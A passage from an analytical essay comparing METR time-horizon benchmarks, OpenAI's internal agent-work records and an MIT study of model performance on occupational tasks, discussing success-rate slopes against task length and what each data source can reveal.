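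The growth rate matters more than today's gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. If reliability on real work improves much more slowly than that, the gap will widen. Two success rates from each of two months, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to show whether this is happening.

### Why an hour at work isn't an hour on a benchmark

Insiders usually know a project's code and history, unlike METR's testers. If that makes them ten times as fast as the testers, the most Naam allows for, the remaining gaps would be only three- or fourfold. But the full correction applies only if OpenAI estimated how long an insider would take, and its September report refers only to the time a human would take.

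Agents also often lack context. A colleague may know that a certain test always fails on Mondays or that another team is about to delete a library. An agent without this information can do skilled work and still get the wrong result.

Real instructions are also vaguer. As Lee points out, benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while the goals of a real project may change as people work on it. A researcher might ask for a faster data loader and remember an hour later that it has to run on older machines too. If the researcher has to step in, the agent hasn't finished the task alone, even if it would have succeeded with a complete description from the start. Vague instructions explain some of the gap but don't remove it, because anyone who delegates work has to describe it.

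It's less clear whether companies judge success more strictly than METR does. A repair can pass every test and still be too messy for a maintainer to accept, and METR found lower performance when it judged an agent's work as a whole. But OpenAI's judge was an AI agent, which could be too lenient. Udinmwen notes that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction, and a classifier may miss a fault that the researcher discovers a week later.

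These differences multiply. If insiders are five times as fast as METR's testers, and vague instructions and stricter standards each halve the length of task an agent can finish, together they would account for a factor of 20, leaving less than a factor of two of Naam's 33 unexplained. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the factors on the same tasks, but the benchmark and the company data could both be right despite the gap.

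### Waves or a rising tide?

OpenAI's researchers are unusual workers doing an unusual job. A much broader study asked people in hundreds of ordinary occupations to judge what models produced. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the study in April, explains that AI could take workers by surprise if models go from almost never succeeding at a kind of work to almost always succeeding within a few years.

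Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call that pattern a crashing wave, in contrast to a rising tide, which is a steady improvement across tasks of every length. They distinguish the two by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When it falls steeply, a small improvement in the model takes a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success, whereas when it falls gradually, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length.

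The study began with the US government's O\*NET database of work tasks. GPT-4 identified the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example.

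People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The July version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and about 60,800 ratings. The median task would take a person 2.75 hours.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success hardly depended on length. The researchers fitted the curve

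log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes of human time)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The second number, −0.27, is the slope. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's original data in the same way, they got −1.08, four times as steep. The table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on 63% of one-hour tasks.

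| Human time | MIT slope | METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

The METR slope is flatter because it combines models of very different ability. GPT-5's own curve on METR's original tasks has a slope of about −1.9 in these units. Mertens and colleagues also checked individual models, and even their steepest curves were much flatter than METR's.

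Leading models from 2025 did better than those from 2023–24 at every task length, but success fell at nearly the same rate for both groups as tasks got longer (slopes of −0.28 and −0.27, respectively). On 90-minute tasks, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

The slope also varied between occupations. It was −0.39 in personal care and service and −0.29 in computing and mathematics, but in many fields, including law, it was indistinguishable from zero. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. These averages cover only the parts of those jobs that a model can do in text.

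If the trend continued, models would reach minimally sufficient quality on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Why the MIT curve is so much flatter

A time horizon means very little on such a flat curve. Taken literally, the MIT formula gives a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. The researchers calculate that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates, but with this slope, success has to rise by only about two percentage points to double that length. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. The failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

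They also tested some mundane explanations for the difference from METR's results. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which might steepen its curve, but removing the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length are noisy, and such noise flattens a curve, but the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

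Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. Their tasks are open-ended and draw on many kinds of knowledge, and a decent memo doesn't usually fail because of one bad sentence. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite right answer, like finding a subtle bug.

The format probably contributes as well. Every example had to fit in a short prompt, and models had to answer in at most 700 words, with no files to open or software to operate. Most of a real ten-hour job may be finding information that the prompt already supplies. The researchers point out that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words. That is a fair reply about the limit, but it doesn't address the work the format removed, so the models may not have done the same task that takes a person ten hours.

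Their theory of the curve supports this reading. They assume that the number of dependent steps in a task grows as some power of its length, and that one fatal mistake ruins the answer. The slope then equals the negative of that power divided by a measure of how much a model's endurance varies. If this variation is equal in both studies, and the number of dependent steps in METR's tasks grows in proportion to their length, the MIT slope implies a power of one quarter. A task ten times as long would have only about 1.8 times as many dependent steps, so small errors would have little chance to compound.

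AI seems to do much worse on whole projects. The April announcement mentions findings that it was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, although it could already write acceptable answers to most of the MIT prompts.

The study also can't rule out jumps on single tasks. Each worker rated one answer from each of five models, which isn't enough to estimate how often any one model succeeds at a particular task. If a tenth of tasks at every length went from never solved to always solved each year, average success would rise by ten points a year, and the curve of success against task length would stay nearly flat. The observed rise was between 7.9 and 10 points a year. The averages would therefore show gradual improvement even though people whose work was in that tenth saw an abrupt change.

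### What work records can reveal about causes

Records of real work are the best check on whether benchmark gains carry over to jobs people want done, and OpenAI's records suggest that many do. They are much less useful for identifying the cause, because between March and October OpenAI's researchers got new models and also used far more computation. According to ixbt.com, the median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Infobae reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May.

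If agents spent some of that extra time thinking longer or checking their work, longer reasoning may partly explain the higher success rates. But two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, so much of the growth in total running time came from doing more jobs in parallel, and the total doesn't show how much longer each job got.

Surveys don't help much with causes either. In one OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That is strong evidence that they find the new model useful, but they may have preferred it because it reasoned better, used tools better or worked faster.

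The MIT study tested models without tools or repeated action, so it is better evidence that some gains don't depend on agents. Models improved at single written answers across a wide range of occupations. Those gains could still have come from longer reasoning before the answer, because the researchers used each model's default settings and didn't compare reasoning on with reasoning off.

OpenAI's records of interventions would better show where agents get stuck if OpenAI separately counted the times researchers supplied a missing fact, replaced a bad plan or corrected one faulty step. To find out how much the model itself contributed, OpenAI could give a random half of newly delegated jobs to the March model, with October's version of Codex and the same token budget. Random assignment would also keep changes in what researchers delegate from skewing the comparison, as long as they didn't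 know which model would get each job.
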